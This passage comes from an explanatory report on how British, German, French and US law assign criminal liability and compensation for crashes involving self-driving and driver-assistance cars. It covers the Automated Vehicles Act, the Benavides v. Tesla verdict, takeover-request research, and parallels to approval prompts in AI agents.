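The user and the company can also be responsible for the same event. In the earlier example of a collision at 14 seconds, the user had ignored a demand to take over and lost their immunity. If the driving feature was still engaged, the vehicle might also have committed a traffic infraction, for which the regulator could sanction the company.

### Vehicles with no user-in-charge

A driverless taxi has nobody in the driving seat to deal with a flat tyre or a sick passenger. It still needs an authorised self-driving entity to answer for how it drives, but it also needs a licensed no-user-in-charge operator to oversee the journey. Under section 12 of the Act, this operator would have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems, and have to meet similar tests of repute, finances and competence.

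The Department for Transport's examples of such problems are maintenance needs, limitations of the driving system, passengers in difficulty, badly placed loads, and emergencies that require contact with the public or the authorities. An operator might therefore have to track its vehicles, talk to passengers remotely and send help. Its staff could also identify an object that confuses the car or suggest a path around it. The department says this assistance should not be critical to safety, and the system should keep final responsibility for how the car drives. Remote driving, where a person steers and brakes from a control centre, carries added risks such as a delayed or lost connection. The department is considering when to allow it.

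One company can be both the entity and the operator. If they are separate, which one is responsible depends on what caused the problem. If a driverless taxi runs a red light because its software misread the signal, the entity faces the sanctions. If the only cause was dirty cameras that the operator's licence required it to clean, the regulator can act against the operator for breaching its licence, but cannot fine the entity for the infraction or issue it with a compliance or redress notice. The government could still vary, suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation, because section 8 has no exception for the operator's failures. If the software and the dirty cameras both contributed, the entity can also be fined or issued with a notice, because sections 34 to 36 protect it only if the operator's failure "wholly caused" the infraction. An operator that hires a contractor to clean the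 cameras remains responsible to the regulator.

This licensing scheme does not exist yet. Section 12 only gives ministers the power to create it, and the department was still collecting evidence on its design in early 2026. Several companies have been testing driverless vehicles in London and hoped to launch passenger services before the end of the year. A human taxi driver could at least notice an assault, medical emergency or coercion and call for help. The London Assembly Transport Committee reported in October that it had not heard convincing plans to protect passengers in these situations.

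### How an injured pedestrian gets paid

None of these sanctions guarantees money for someone hit by a self-driving car. A redress notice can order the company to pay a victim, but the regulator decides whether to issue one. The main route to compensation is the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, which makes the vehicle's insurer pay first. Its rules on insurers have been in force since 21 April 2021 but apply only to vehicles on an official list. The 2024 Act provides for authorisation to replace that list.

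Suppose an authorised, insured car is driving itself along a high street when it hits a pedestrian crossing the road while looking at a phone. The pedestrian's injuries and lost earnings come to £100,000.

The pedestrian claims against the insurer. Under section 2 of the 2018 Act, the pedestrian must show that the car was driving itself, that it caused the accident at least in part, and that they suffered harm as a result. They do not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. Such proof would probably require expert evidence and access to the company's data.

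The car's records should show whether the system was engaged. The Law Commissions recommended storing the time and place of each activation, deactivation and detected collision for 39 months, which covers the usual three-year limit for injury claims plus three months to retrieve the data. The Department for Transport is considering making this compulsory and requiring companies to share the data that insurers need. If the records show that a human was driving, the pedestrian must prove that the driver was negligent, although the car's insurance should cover that claim too.

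Next, the court considers the pedestrian's own carelessness. Courts normally compare the fault of the two sides, but a car cannot legally be at fault, so section 6 of the 2018 Act treats the car's behaviour as if it were the insurer's fault. If the court decides that the pedestrian was 25 per cent responsible, the insurer pays £75,000.

Once a judgment, arbitration award or enforceable agreement has fixed the amount, section 5 allows the insurer to claim the money back from anyone else who was liable to the pedestrian. If another driver had negligently forced the car off course, the insurer could claim from that driver, whose own insurer would normally pay. If defective software caused the crash, it could claim from the manufacturer under product liability law. If the insurer recovers more than it paid out, it must give the pedestrian the difference.

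Section 5 does not make anyone liable who was not already liable. Nor does Part 1 of the 2024 Act make the authorised self-driving entity automatically liable to the pedestrian, so the insurer needs another ground for claiming against it, such as negligence or a defective product. The difficult task of proving a defect falls to the insurer instead of the pedestrian. If the insurer fails, the company that answers to the regulator for the crash might pay none of the compensation. The insurer bears the loss and may pass it on to car owners through higher premiums.

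If the car was uninsured, section 2 does not help the pedestrian unless the car belongs to a public body exempt from compulsory insurance, in which case that body must pay. Victims of ordinary uninsured drivers can claim compensation from the Motor Insurers' Bureau. The Department for Transport says it is working with the bureau to give victims of uninsured self-driving cars a way to claim.

### Careless users and missed updates

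The 2018 Act also covers the person in the driving seat. Ordinary motor insurance does not compensate drivers for injuries they cause to themselves, but a user hurt while the car drives itself can claim from the insurer. Under section 3, the insurer owes the user nothing if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car start driving itself when it was not appropriate.

A user who engages the system in unsuitably heavy rain might therefore be immune from prosecution but unable to claim for a broken arm. The word "wholly" makes the exception hard for the insurer to establish, since the user could reply that the car should not have allowed the system to start. The exception applies only to the user's own claim, so the insurer must still compensate an injured pedestrian.

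Section 4 deals with altered software and missed updates. An insurer can refuse or limit a claim for an insured person's own losses if the accident was a direct result of either of these:

- software changes that the policy prohibits, which the person made or knew about;
- a failure to install an update that the person knew, or should have known, was safety-critical.

An update is safety-critical if the car would be unsafe to use without it. Suppose the car hit the pedestrian because its owner had ignored three weeks of warnings to install such an update. The insurer must still pay the pedestrian £75,000, but can recover that sum from the owner if the policy allows it. The owner could therefore face a large bill for neglecting the software, even though nobody could prosecute them for the car's driving. The government could avoid many such cases by requiring cars to disable self-driving until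 the update is installed.

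## Where assistance ends and self-driving begins: Level 2 and Level 3 compared

Under British law, responsibility can shift away from the person in the driving seat only if the car can drive safely and legally without human monitoring. If the car needs someone to monitor it, that person is an ordinary driver, however rarely the system makes a mistake.

### The monitoring test

The Law Commissions, who proposed this test in 2022, identified three things that a person might monitor:

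- the surroundings, such as a child about to step off the kerb;
- the vehicle, such as a brake that has stopped working properly;
- the way the system drives, such as a habit of drifting towards the next lane.

A self-driving feature must be safe even if no human is checking any of them.

Under Parliament's version of the test, in section 1 of the Automated Vehicles Act, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". A test driver with hands hovering over the wheel is monitoring in this sense, unlike a user who glances up and notices that the car has braked late. A company therefore can't pass the test just by showing that its cars rarely crash with test drivers on board, since the drivers may have prevented some crashes.

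The Law Commissions first suggested a looser test of self-driving for cars that staff watch from a control room. A significant minority of respondents thought it strange that a car should be disqualified if the person watching it sat inside but not if they did the same job from elsewhere. Several developers added that their remote staff would respond to alerts from the car, not watch for hazards. The Commissions then adopted one test for both cases, so a company cannot get driver assistance classed as self-driving by moving the supervisor out of the car.

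### Staying receptive without watching

A user-in-charge does not have to monitor the car but must stay receptive to a request to take over. SAE explains the difference between monitoring and being receptive with the example of a fire alarm, which people can respond to without watching it. Similarly, someone absorbed in a film on the car's screen can respond to a clear alert if it gives them enough time to understand what is happening on the road.

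The Law Commissions thought a car that depends on a human response can still be self-driving, provided it reduces the danger if nobody responds, at least by making a controlled stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. Some respondents had argued that such a car is not really driving itself.

The Commissions were much less willing to make users respond to events when the car has given no alert. SAE's standard, for example, expects a Level 3 user whose tyre bursts to feel the car handling badly, switch on the hazard lights and steer to the side of the road. The Commissions thought this unrealistic, since even attentive drivers often panic and brake hard, which is dangerous. Someone who has just looked up from a film is unlikely to do better. Crashes involving tyre blow-outs killed 612 people in the United States in 2019.

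Germany and France also expect users to notice some things for themselves. A German user must take over if "obvious circumstances" show that the conditions for using the system no longer exist. When the upper house of the German parliament debated the rule, the examples included bad weather and important road signs, which a person not looking at the road could easily miss. French users must stop when a police officer orders them to, and must make way for emergency vehicles, which they may not hear over loud music.

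The Law Commissions had "grave reservations" about all these duties. They feared that legislators would base them on the system's weaknesses rather than on what a distracted person can realistically notice. Companies could then blame users for the system's failures. Under the Commissions' recommendation, a car that cannot cope with a flood or an ambulance must recognise the problem and issue a transition demand. It need not handle something as unlikely as a plane landing on the motorway. Users should still deal with a small fire inside the car, which the Commissions did not regard as part of driving.

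The British test does not match any SAE level, so "Level 3" is only an approximate name for a British feature that needs a user-in-charge. The test requires more of the car than Level 3 does, because the user does not have to notice breakdowns, but less than Level 4 does, because the car may rely on the user to respond to a transition demand. The Commissions also found the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 too unclear for legal use, since a stop in the middle of a lane might be acceptable at either level.

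### Why the user of a Level 2 system is liable

The Law Commissions justified a sharp legal division between driver assistance and self-driving by arguing that people either pay attention or they do not. At Level 2, the car's safety depends partly on the driver's attention. In an invented example, a system makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles, and attentive drivers correct 99 out of 100 of these mistakes. The car then crashes about once every million miles. If the drivers stop watching, it crashes about once every 10,000 miles. The lower crash rate depends on both the system and the driver, so it does not show that the system is safe without a driver watching. A law that released these drivers from responsibility would leave nobody with a duty to catch the mistakes.

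People are bad at this kind of supervision. The Law Commissions cite research that found people have more difficulty monitoring a task passively than taking an active part in it. They also quote a study that describes the worst case as a system that fails often enough to be dangerous but too rarely to keep its supervisor alert. Drivers can therefore become worse at supervising a Level 2 system as it becomes more reliable. Users of an AI agent could have the same problem if the agent is nearly always right but its terms of use require them to check everything.

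The Level 2 rule is therefore somewhat unfair to drivers, who are legally responsible for a task that the technology makes harder to do well. Britain has kept the driver's full duty in place. The Commissions instead wanted to give manufacturers a clear commercial reason to build cars that are safe without supervision, and a company that could sell driver assistance as "self-driving" would have less reason to build them.

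### Restrictions on marketing

Drivers can only do what the law expects of them if they know which kind of system they have. The Law Commissions cited evidence that many do not, and concluded that existing consumer law was too cumbersome and uncertain to deal with misleading advertising for driving technology. Part 4 of the Automated Vehicles Act creates two offences to address this problem, which take effect on 7 January 2027.

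The offence in section 78 reserves certain words for authorised vehicles. Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists eight terms: "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous", "autonomous driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving". The restrictions on "automated" and "autonomous" apply only to descriptions of what the whole vehicle can do, so a company may still advertise "autonomous emergency braking".

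Section 79 covers any other marketing that is likely to confuse drivers about whether an unauthorised car can drive itself. It applies to terms such as "robotaxi" and "AI driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles*. "Autopilot", Tesla's name for its best-known driver-assistance system, is not one of the eight reserved terms, so a prosecutor would probably have to rely on section 79 and show that the name was likely to confuse people.

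Under section 79(2), a court must assume that an unauthorised vehicle cannot drive itself safely and legally. A manufacturer therefore cannot defend itself by proving that its car drives extremely well. It must obtain authorisation before telling customers that they can stop watching.

Either offence can lead to an unlimited fine and up to two years in prison. A director or manager is also guilty if the company committed the offence with their consent or through their neglect. A company accused of confusing drivers has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions to avoid doing so. Businesses that did not write the advertisement or supply the car, such as publishers, also have some protection. Morgan Lewis notes that the same advertisement might also breach general consumer law. In that case, the Competition and Markets Authority can act without going to court and impose a penalty of up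 to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover or £300,000, whichever is greater.

The Department for Transport argues, in a policy paper quoted by Pinsent Masons, that exaggerated claims about driver assistance also reduce trust in genuine self-driving vehicles. Pressure over names is growing elsewhere in Europe. Tesla used to call its more advanced driver-assistance system Full Self-Driving there, although the driver had to supervise it. Salisbury (2026) reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* that the company has renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving, partly to win the votes it needs for approval across the European Union. Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, had called the old name "misleading".

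### Benavides v. Tesla: when the maker shares the blame

The driver is responsible for a Level 2 car, but its manufacturer can also be liable for a crash. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, although the driver had not been watching the road.

Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that George McGee dropped a phone while driving a 2019 Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. McGee bent down to look for the phone and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

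Tesla blamed McGee. A similar strategy had worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. *Benavides* was different because the people suing Tesla had not been using the car. Before trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed their claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation. The misrepresentation claim failed because Tesla owed the victims no direct duty that could support it, as the defence law firm WSHB explains in *Benavides v. Tesla*. But Bloom held that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective even though McGee had been careless.

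At trial, the victims' lawyers argued that the car lacked three safeguards:

- a location limit to stop drivers from using Autopilot on roads like this one;
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention;
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

The plaintiffs also attacked Tesla's marketing. Their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said in closing arguments that the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*.

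The jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash and McGee 67 per cent. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter rather than compensate. McGee had already settled with the victims separately.

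Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's web page *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the court does not appear to have ruled as of December 2026.

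The Chamber, which represents American businesses, supports Tesla in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed jointly with three other trade groups. It points out that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. No car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, the Chamber argues, and drivers do not need a warning that looking for a phone at speed is dangerous. Florida law judges a design by what was technically possible when the company made the product. The three missing safeguards were not standard in 2019, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane could make a car stop suddenly and needlessly, causing other collisions.

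Two of those safeguards did exist, however. Since 2017, General Motors had been selling a driver-assistance system called Super Cruise, which worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check where the driver was looking. That doesn't prove that either safeguard would have prevented this crash. The victims' best argument is that McGee might have paid more attention if Autopilot had been unavailable on that road.

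The Chamber also warns that the verdict will discourage innovation. It argues that the jury punished Tesla for leaving out extra safeguards only because the company had provided one useful safety technology. If McGee had crashed an older car with no driver assistance, probably nobody would have sued the manufacturer. This concern is serious because some driver-assistance features prevent crashes. But a system that steers for long periods also changes how people drive, and its manufacturer is better placed than any single driver to know how often users stop watching and to design for it.

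The punitive damages may be the most vulnerable part of the judgment. They are almost five times Tesla's share of the compensation, and the Chamber argues that both Florida law and the US Constitution forbid such a large award. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the whole judgment, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If it does not, they want the punitive award reduced to three times the compensation, which would be about $128 million if calculated from Tesla's share.

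The verdict binds no other court, and the appeal could still overturn it. But the case shows that when a car only assists its driver, criminal liability and liability for compensation can be assigned differently. Traffic law treated McGee as the only driver, yet a jury could still divide liability for compensation between McGee and the company whose design may have encouraged inattention. An AI company that tells users to check an agent's work could face a similar argument if its product makes careful checking unlikely.

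### Level 3 rules in Germany, France and two American states

Legislators outside Britain have disagreed about how much responsibility should move when a Level 3 system is driving, and who should take it on.

Germany has allowed such systems since 2017. Under section 1a of the Road Traffic Act, a person who activates an automated driving function and uses it to control the vehicle is still its driver, even when not steering. Section 1b allows this driver to turn their attention away from the traffic, but they must stay ready to take over without undue delay when the system asks or when obvious circumstances require it.

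German drivers therefore have no equivalent of the British immunity and must rely on the general principle that traffic offences require at least negligence. If the car speeds while the user is reading a magazine, as the law permits, the user has probably not been negligent. No company is prosecuted in the user's place, and German criminal law generally applies only to individuals. Prosecutors might still charge an engineer whose own carelessness caused a death.

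Compensation hardly changes, because in Germany it already rested mainly on the strict liability of the vehicle's keeper, who is usually its owner. Under section 7, the keeper is liable for injuries the vehicle causes on the road, whether a human or a computer was driving, and the keeper's compulsory insurance pays. The driver is also liable under section 18, unless they can show they were not at fault. Parliament did raise the limits on strict liability when an automated function causes the harm, from €5 million to €10 million for deaths and injuries and from €1 million to €2 million for property damage. If a defect caused the crash, the insurer can try to recover its money from the manufacturer.

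Section 63a requires the car to record its position and the time whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system asks the driver to take over, or the system develops a technical fault. Anyone who needs the data for a claim against the keeper can obtain it. The normal storage period is six months, or three years if the vehicle has been in an accident. The Law Commissions recommended 39 months for Britain.

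France goes further in changing criminal liability. Under article L123-1 of the Highway Code, the driver is not criminally responsible for offences resulting from the car's manoeuvres while an automated system controls it within the system's conditions of use. The driver becomes responsible again after taking control, or if the transition period ends without the driver responding. The driver is always responsible for obeying the police and giving way to emergency vehicles.

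Article L123-2 makes the manufacturer, or its representative in the European Union, criminally liable in the driver's place if the system kills or injures someone. The prosecution must prove that the company was at fault. In Britain, the responsible company instead answers to a regulator, which can act over ordinary traffic infractions without proving fault.

French compensation law was already generous to victims. The Badinter law of 1985 requires the driver or keeper of a vehicle involved in an accident to compensate the people it injures, and the driver's or keeper's insurer pays. A pedestrian's ordinary carelessness does not reduce the award for an injury. The British pedestrian who lost 25 per cent of their compensation for looking at a phone would probably have received the full amount in France.

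Florida and California show how widely American rules vary. Since July 2019, section 316.85 of Florida's statutes has treated an engaged automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for the purposes of traffic law, even if a person is inside. This did not help McGee, because Autopilot could not perform the whole driving task and the crash happened before the rule took effect. A computer system also cannot pay a fine or appear in court, and section 316.85 does not name a company to answer for it. Read literally, the section treats the system as the operator for as long as it is engaged, even after a request to take over goes unanswered.

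California takes almost the opposite approach. Section 38750 of its Vehicle Code defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever engaged the technology. Someone using a Level 3 system is therefore still the operator while looking away from the road, and could in principle be ticketed if the car speeds. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send manufacturers a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, but the notices are mainly for cars with nobody in the driver's seat.

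Neither state has created an insurance scheme like Britain's for people injured by Level 3 cars. A victim generally has to prove that someone was negligent or that the product was defective, as in *Benavides*.

| Place | Criminal liability while the system drives | Compensation | When the human becomes responsible again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Leaves the user; a company faces regulatory sanctions | The vehicle's insurer pays first | On taking control, or when the transition period ends |
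| Germany | The user is still the driver, but is probably not at fault if using the system properly | Stays with the keeper, whose insurer pays | Without undue delay after a request or in obvious circumstances |
| France | Leaves the driver; the manufacturer answers for deaths and injuries caused by its fault | Stays with the driver or keeper, whose insurer pays | On taking control, or when the transition period ends; police orders and emergency vehicles remain the driver's concern |
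| Florida | The system counts as the operator, but no company is named | Ordinary negligence and product liability | When the system is no longer engaged |
| California | Stays with the person in the driver's seat | Ordinary negligence and product liability | The person's responsibility never leaves |

Germany and France could leave their compensation rules largely unchanged because their law already protected most people injured by vehicles, whoever was driving. British drivers are normally liable only for negligence, so Parliament had to create a new claim against the insurer. How much the law has to change when a machine takes over a task therefore depends partly on how a country already compensates people for accidents.

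### Mercedes-Benz and the retreat from Level 3

Mercedes-Benz was the first company to offer a Level 3 system in the United States. Its Drive Pilot feature let drivers take their hands off the wheel and their eyes off the road. In America it worked only in California and Nevada, at up to about 40 miles per hour, according to WardsAuto. In Germany its maximum speed eventually reached 95 kilometres (59 miles) per hour, Carscoops reports.

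In 2022, the magazine Road & Track reported that Mercedes-Benz would accept legal responsibility for the car while Drive Pilot was engaged. Many people took this to mean that the company would pay for any crash. The safety engineer Philip Koopman objected that Mercedes-Benz appeared to be accepting only its existing liability for defective products.

Even on a generous reading, the promise was limited. It applied only while the system was engaged, so it did not cover a crash after the driver had taken over. The company could also still blame a driver who had ignored a request to take over. The promise concerned compensation more than criminal liability. A carmaker can agree to pay a victim or reimburse a customer, but it cannot change who counts as the operator under California's Vehicle Code. An injured pedestrian might also struggle to enforce a statement the company made to journalists.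 Under the British Act, by contrast, the responsible company cannot withdraw from its duties to the regulator by changing its public position.

Drive Pilot has since largely disappeared from the company's plans. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* reports that the revised flagship S-Class will not include it, and cites high costs, limited usefulness and changes among suppliers. American customers had to buy a car with the right equipment and then pay $2,500 a year, according to InsideEVs. Mercedes-Benz told WardsAuto that it had reassessed American regulation and what the feature offered customers. Certifying a Level 3 system in the United States is still complicated, and the process varies from state to state.

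Mercedes-Benz is now promoting MB.Drive Assist Pro, which it calls "Level 2++" and planned to launch across the United States during 2026. Unlike Drive Pilot, it can drive on city streets, but InsideEVs reports that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. The new system works in many more places, and the driver is responsible for supervising it in all of them.

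## Handing responsibility back: takeover requests in cars and approval prompts in AI agents

When a Level 3 car issues a takeover request, legal responsibility for a crash can depend on a difference of a few seconds. In Britain, the user's immunity from prosecution for how the car drives ends when the transition period ends. That is fair only if an ordinary person can do what the law requires in that time. Someone watching a film has to notice the alert, look up, work out what the traffic is doing, choose a response and carry it out.

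Approval prompts in AI agents are the counterpart to a car's transition demand. Before spending money or deleting files, an agent may stop and ask its user to approve the step. If the step causes harm, the company that runs the agent may argue that the user became responsible by approving it.

### What a transition demand must do

Section 7 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* applies to any authorised feature that must be able to ask its user to take over. The government has to set requirements designed to ensure that:

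- anyone who might legally be the user-in-charge can perceive the demand, with particular regard to disabled users;
- the transition period is long enough for the user to prepare to take control and then take it;
- the vehicle keeps driving itself safely and legally during that period;
- the vehicle gives a further alert when the period ends;
- the vehicle copes safely if the user has not taken over by then.

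For the first requirement, the Law Commissions wanted a clear signal that reaches more than one sense. A chime alone would not be enough, because deaf people can hold a driving licence. The second requirement separates preparing to take control from taking it, because a person can grab the wheel in two seconds without knowing that a lorry is alongside.

These duties fall on the minister who writes the rules, and only as far as the minister considers them reasonably practicable. Section 7 gives the person in the seat no right to any particular warning and doesn't specify a number of seconds. The Department for Transport has asked whether there should be a minimum, whether different situations need different kinds of demand, and whether the demand should vary with the user. It has also asked whether every make of car should use the same signals, which would help anyone driving a hired or borrowed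 car.

### Ten seconds and a safe stop

The familiar figure of ten seconds comes from the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), a technical standard for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads at up to 130 kilometres (81 miles) per hour. A demand under this standard has three stages:

1. The car alerts the driver, switches off any film or game on its built-in screen, and carries on driving. It may slow down, but it may not stop unless the situation requires it.
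2. Within four seconds, the car makes the warning more insistent.
3. If the driver has still not responded, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" no earlier than ten seconds after the first alert. It turns on its hazard lights, slows down and stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be its own lane.

At 130 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. Under the standard, it should then aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. Stopping at that rate would take another nine seconds and about 160 metres, so a car with an unresponsive driver would travel more than half a kilometre between the first alert and a standstill.

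If the car knows in advance that it will have to hand over, for example at a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough to complete this stop before it gets there. For events it cannot anticipate, such as roadworks or a load falling from a lorry, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects them. The hazard may then be less than ten seconds away, and the system has to deal with it, braking as hard as necessary if a collision is imminent. The ten-second rule does not apply after a severe failure, when the car may begin its stop immediately.

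The car must also check that the driver is able to respond. It issues a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. It also looks for signs of alertness, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it hasn't detected at least two kinds of sign in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning, then issues a transition demand if 15 seconds pass without a suitable response. If a driver fell asleep, the car could travel for nearly a minute before it began to stop.

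International rules may soon become less specific about how much time a driver gets to take over. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum has approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The United Nations (2026) sent one of these regulations to member countries on 30 July as draft Regulation No. 185, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of those countries object. The Department for Transport noted in 2025 that the draft at that time set no minimum transition period and left manufacturers to justify the period they chose in a safety case.

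This flexibility is useful because a driver absorbed in a film at high speed may need longer to take over than one glancing at a map in a traffic jam. But a company that stops being responsible when the takeover period ends has a reason to keep it short, so a regulator would have to examine the justification for its length closely. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that the role of the fallback user must be clear and consistent across sets of rules.

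### How long drivers take

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate action, such as braking or steering. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. Average takeover times range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds, according to the review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025).

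Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration, not just a visual signal. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing something that occupied their eyes. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* found no consistent effect of age. These results give some support to Britain's plan to allow built-in screens that switch off but not handheld phones. They also suggest that practice might help, although a second takeover within an hour in a laboratory is very different from one six months after the first.

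The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, which makes ten seconds look generous, is a poor guide to what happens on the road. This is partly because many experiments use simulators, where nobody can be hurt and participants know that something will probably happen. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* points out that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

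Speed is also only part of a good takeover. The Greek road-safety observatory NRSO, summarising Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis's review of 51 studies, reports that faster takeovers went with harsher braking and steering and less steady lane-keeping. Haste may not have made the driving worse, since emergencies call for both quick reactions and hard braking. But a regulator who looked only at reaction times could count a panicked swerve as a success. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026), a study of warnings that combine smells and sounds, makes the similar point that an alert can attract attention without leaving enough time to understand the situation.

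The danger can continue after a driver takes back control. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers using Level 2 systems. They examined 2,031 cases in which the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of them, the car came closer to a collision in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before, measured by how soon the two vehicles would have collided at their current speeds. When the driver braked, the most dangerous moment came on average about 1.2 seconds after the handover.

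These drivers were supposed to be watching the road, and many took over without any request from the car. Wang and Zhou's results therefore cannot show how long a Level 3 user needs to bring the car back to safety. Someone who has been watching a film would probably need longer than these drivers did.

### Why the slowest drivers matter most

Suppose 100 drivers using one system all take over in six seconds. With another system, 95 drivers take five seconds and the other five take 25. The average is six seconds in both cases, but if the deadline is ten seconds, everyone using the first system meets it, while one in 20 users of the second misses it. At that rate, a million takeover demands a year would result in 50,000 late responses.

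The law applies to each of those drivers individually. A driver cannot defend a prosecution by showing that others responded in time, and the 95 drivers who responded in five seconds do not help a pedestrian hit by one who took 25.

The main meta-analysis combined averages, so it provides little information about these slow individuals. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), which reused its data, analyzed 519 takeover times, each the mean for a group of people in one experimental condition. In *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), Martens and Zhang, two members of the original team, warned that individual participants could have taken much longer than these means. They described collisions as outliers in the distribution of takeover times.

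Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take over when nothing urgent was happening. The participants took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, as Wang and Zhou report. The longest times show that not everyone will respond to a non-urgent alert within ten seconds. They do not prove that people need 25 seconds, because some of the slow participants may have chosen not to hurry and might have been faster in a real emergency.

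Zhang and colleagues also found that takeover times vary more when the average is longer. A situation that slows down the typical driver therefore tends to slow down some drivers much more. A manufacturer that allowed the average time plus a fixed margin of, say, four seconds would give too little time to more drivers in the situations where takeovers are hardest. It would be better to choose a proportion of users who must be able to respond in time, such as 99 per cent, measure how long they need, and design the safe stop for everyone else.

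### Widen and Koopman's grace period

The law professor William Widen and the safety engineer Philip Koopman propose rules for shared driving in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023). The "awkward middle" covers journeys on which a human and a computer share responsibility for driving, so blame for a crash can be shifted from either one to the other.

They start by treating the computer as a driver that owes other people a duty of care, with the manufacturer liable if it drives negligently. An injured person could then compare the car's driving with that of a careful human, without having to prove a defect in its software. A takeover request would not immediately end the manufacturer's responsibility. The human would have a grace period of at least ten seconds before anyone could blame them for failing to prevent a crash.

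Without a grace period, a system could hand over control when it was already too late to avoid a collision. In 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. Even if nobody designed Autopilot to avoid blame, a rule based only on who was in control at impact would treat the human as the sole driver in such a crash.

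The manufacturer should remain responsible even in emergencies that do not allow ten seconds, however good the system, because the human cannot do anything useful in the time available either, and the manufacturer decided where the system would operate. Drivers might relax if they knew they could not be blamed for ten seconds, but this risk seems minor because they are also in the car and have every reason to avoid a crash.

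Even with a fixed minimum warning time, some drivers may respond too late. A court would still have to decide how to treat a sober, licensed driver who took 12 seconds because they needed to find their glasses. Britain deals with this indirectly by also requiring the car to cope safely if nobody responds in time, so how safely the car stops matters as much as how long the warning lasts.

### The moral crumple zone

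In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist M. C. Elish describes how people may wrongly attribute responsibility to a nearby person who had little control over an automated system. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

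One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, and they put the aircraft into a stall. They made serious mistakes, but the automation had left them with little practice at this kind of flying and then returned control at the most difficult moment. A Level 3 user could be in a similar position with much less training.

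The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 is a harder case. An Uber test car hit Herzberg while its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone. Investigators found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path, and that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed to the crash. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Some of the blame was fair, because Vasquez was not watching the road, which was clearly her duty. The outcome is still troubling because only the person with the least power over the system's design was prosecuted.

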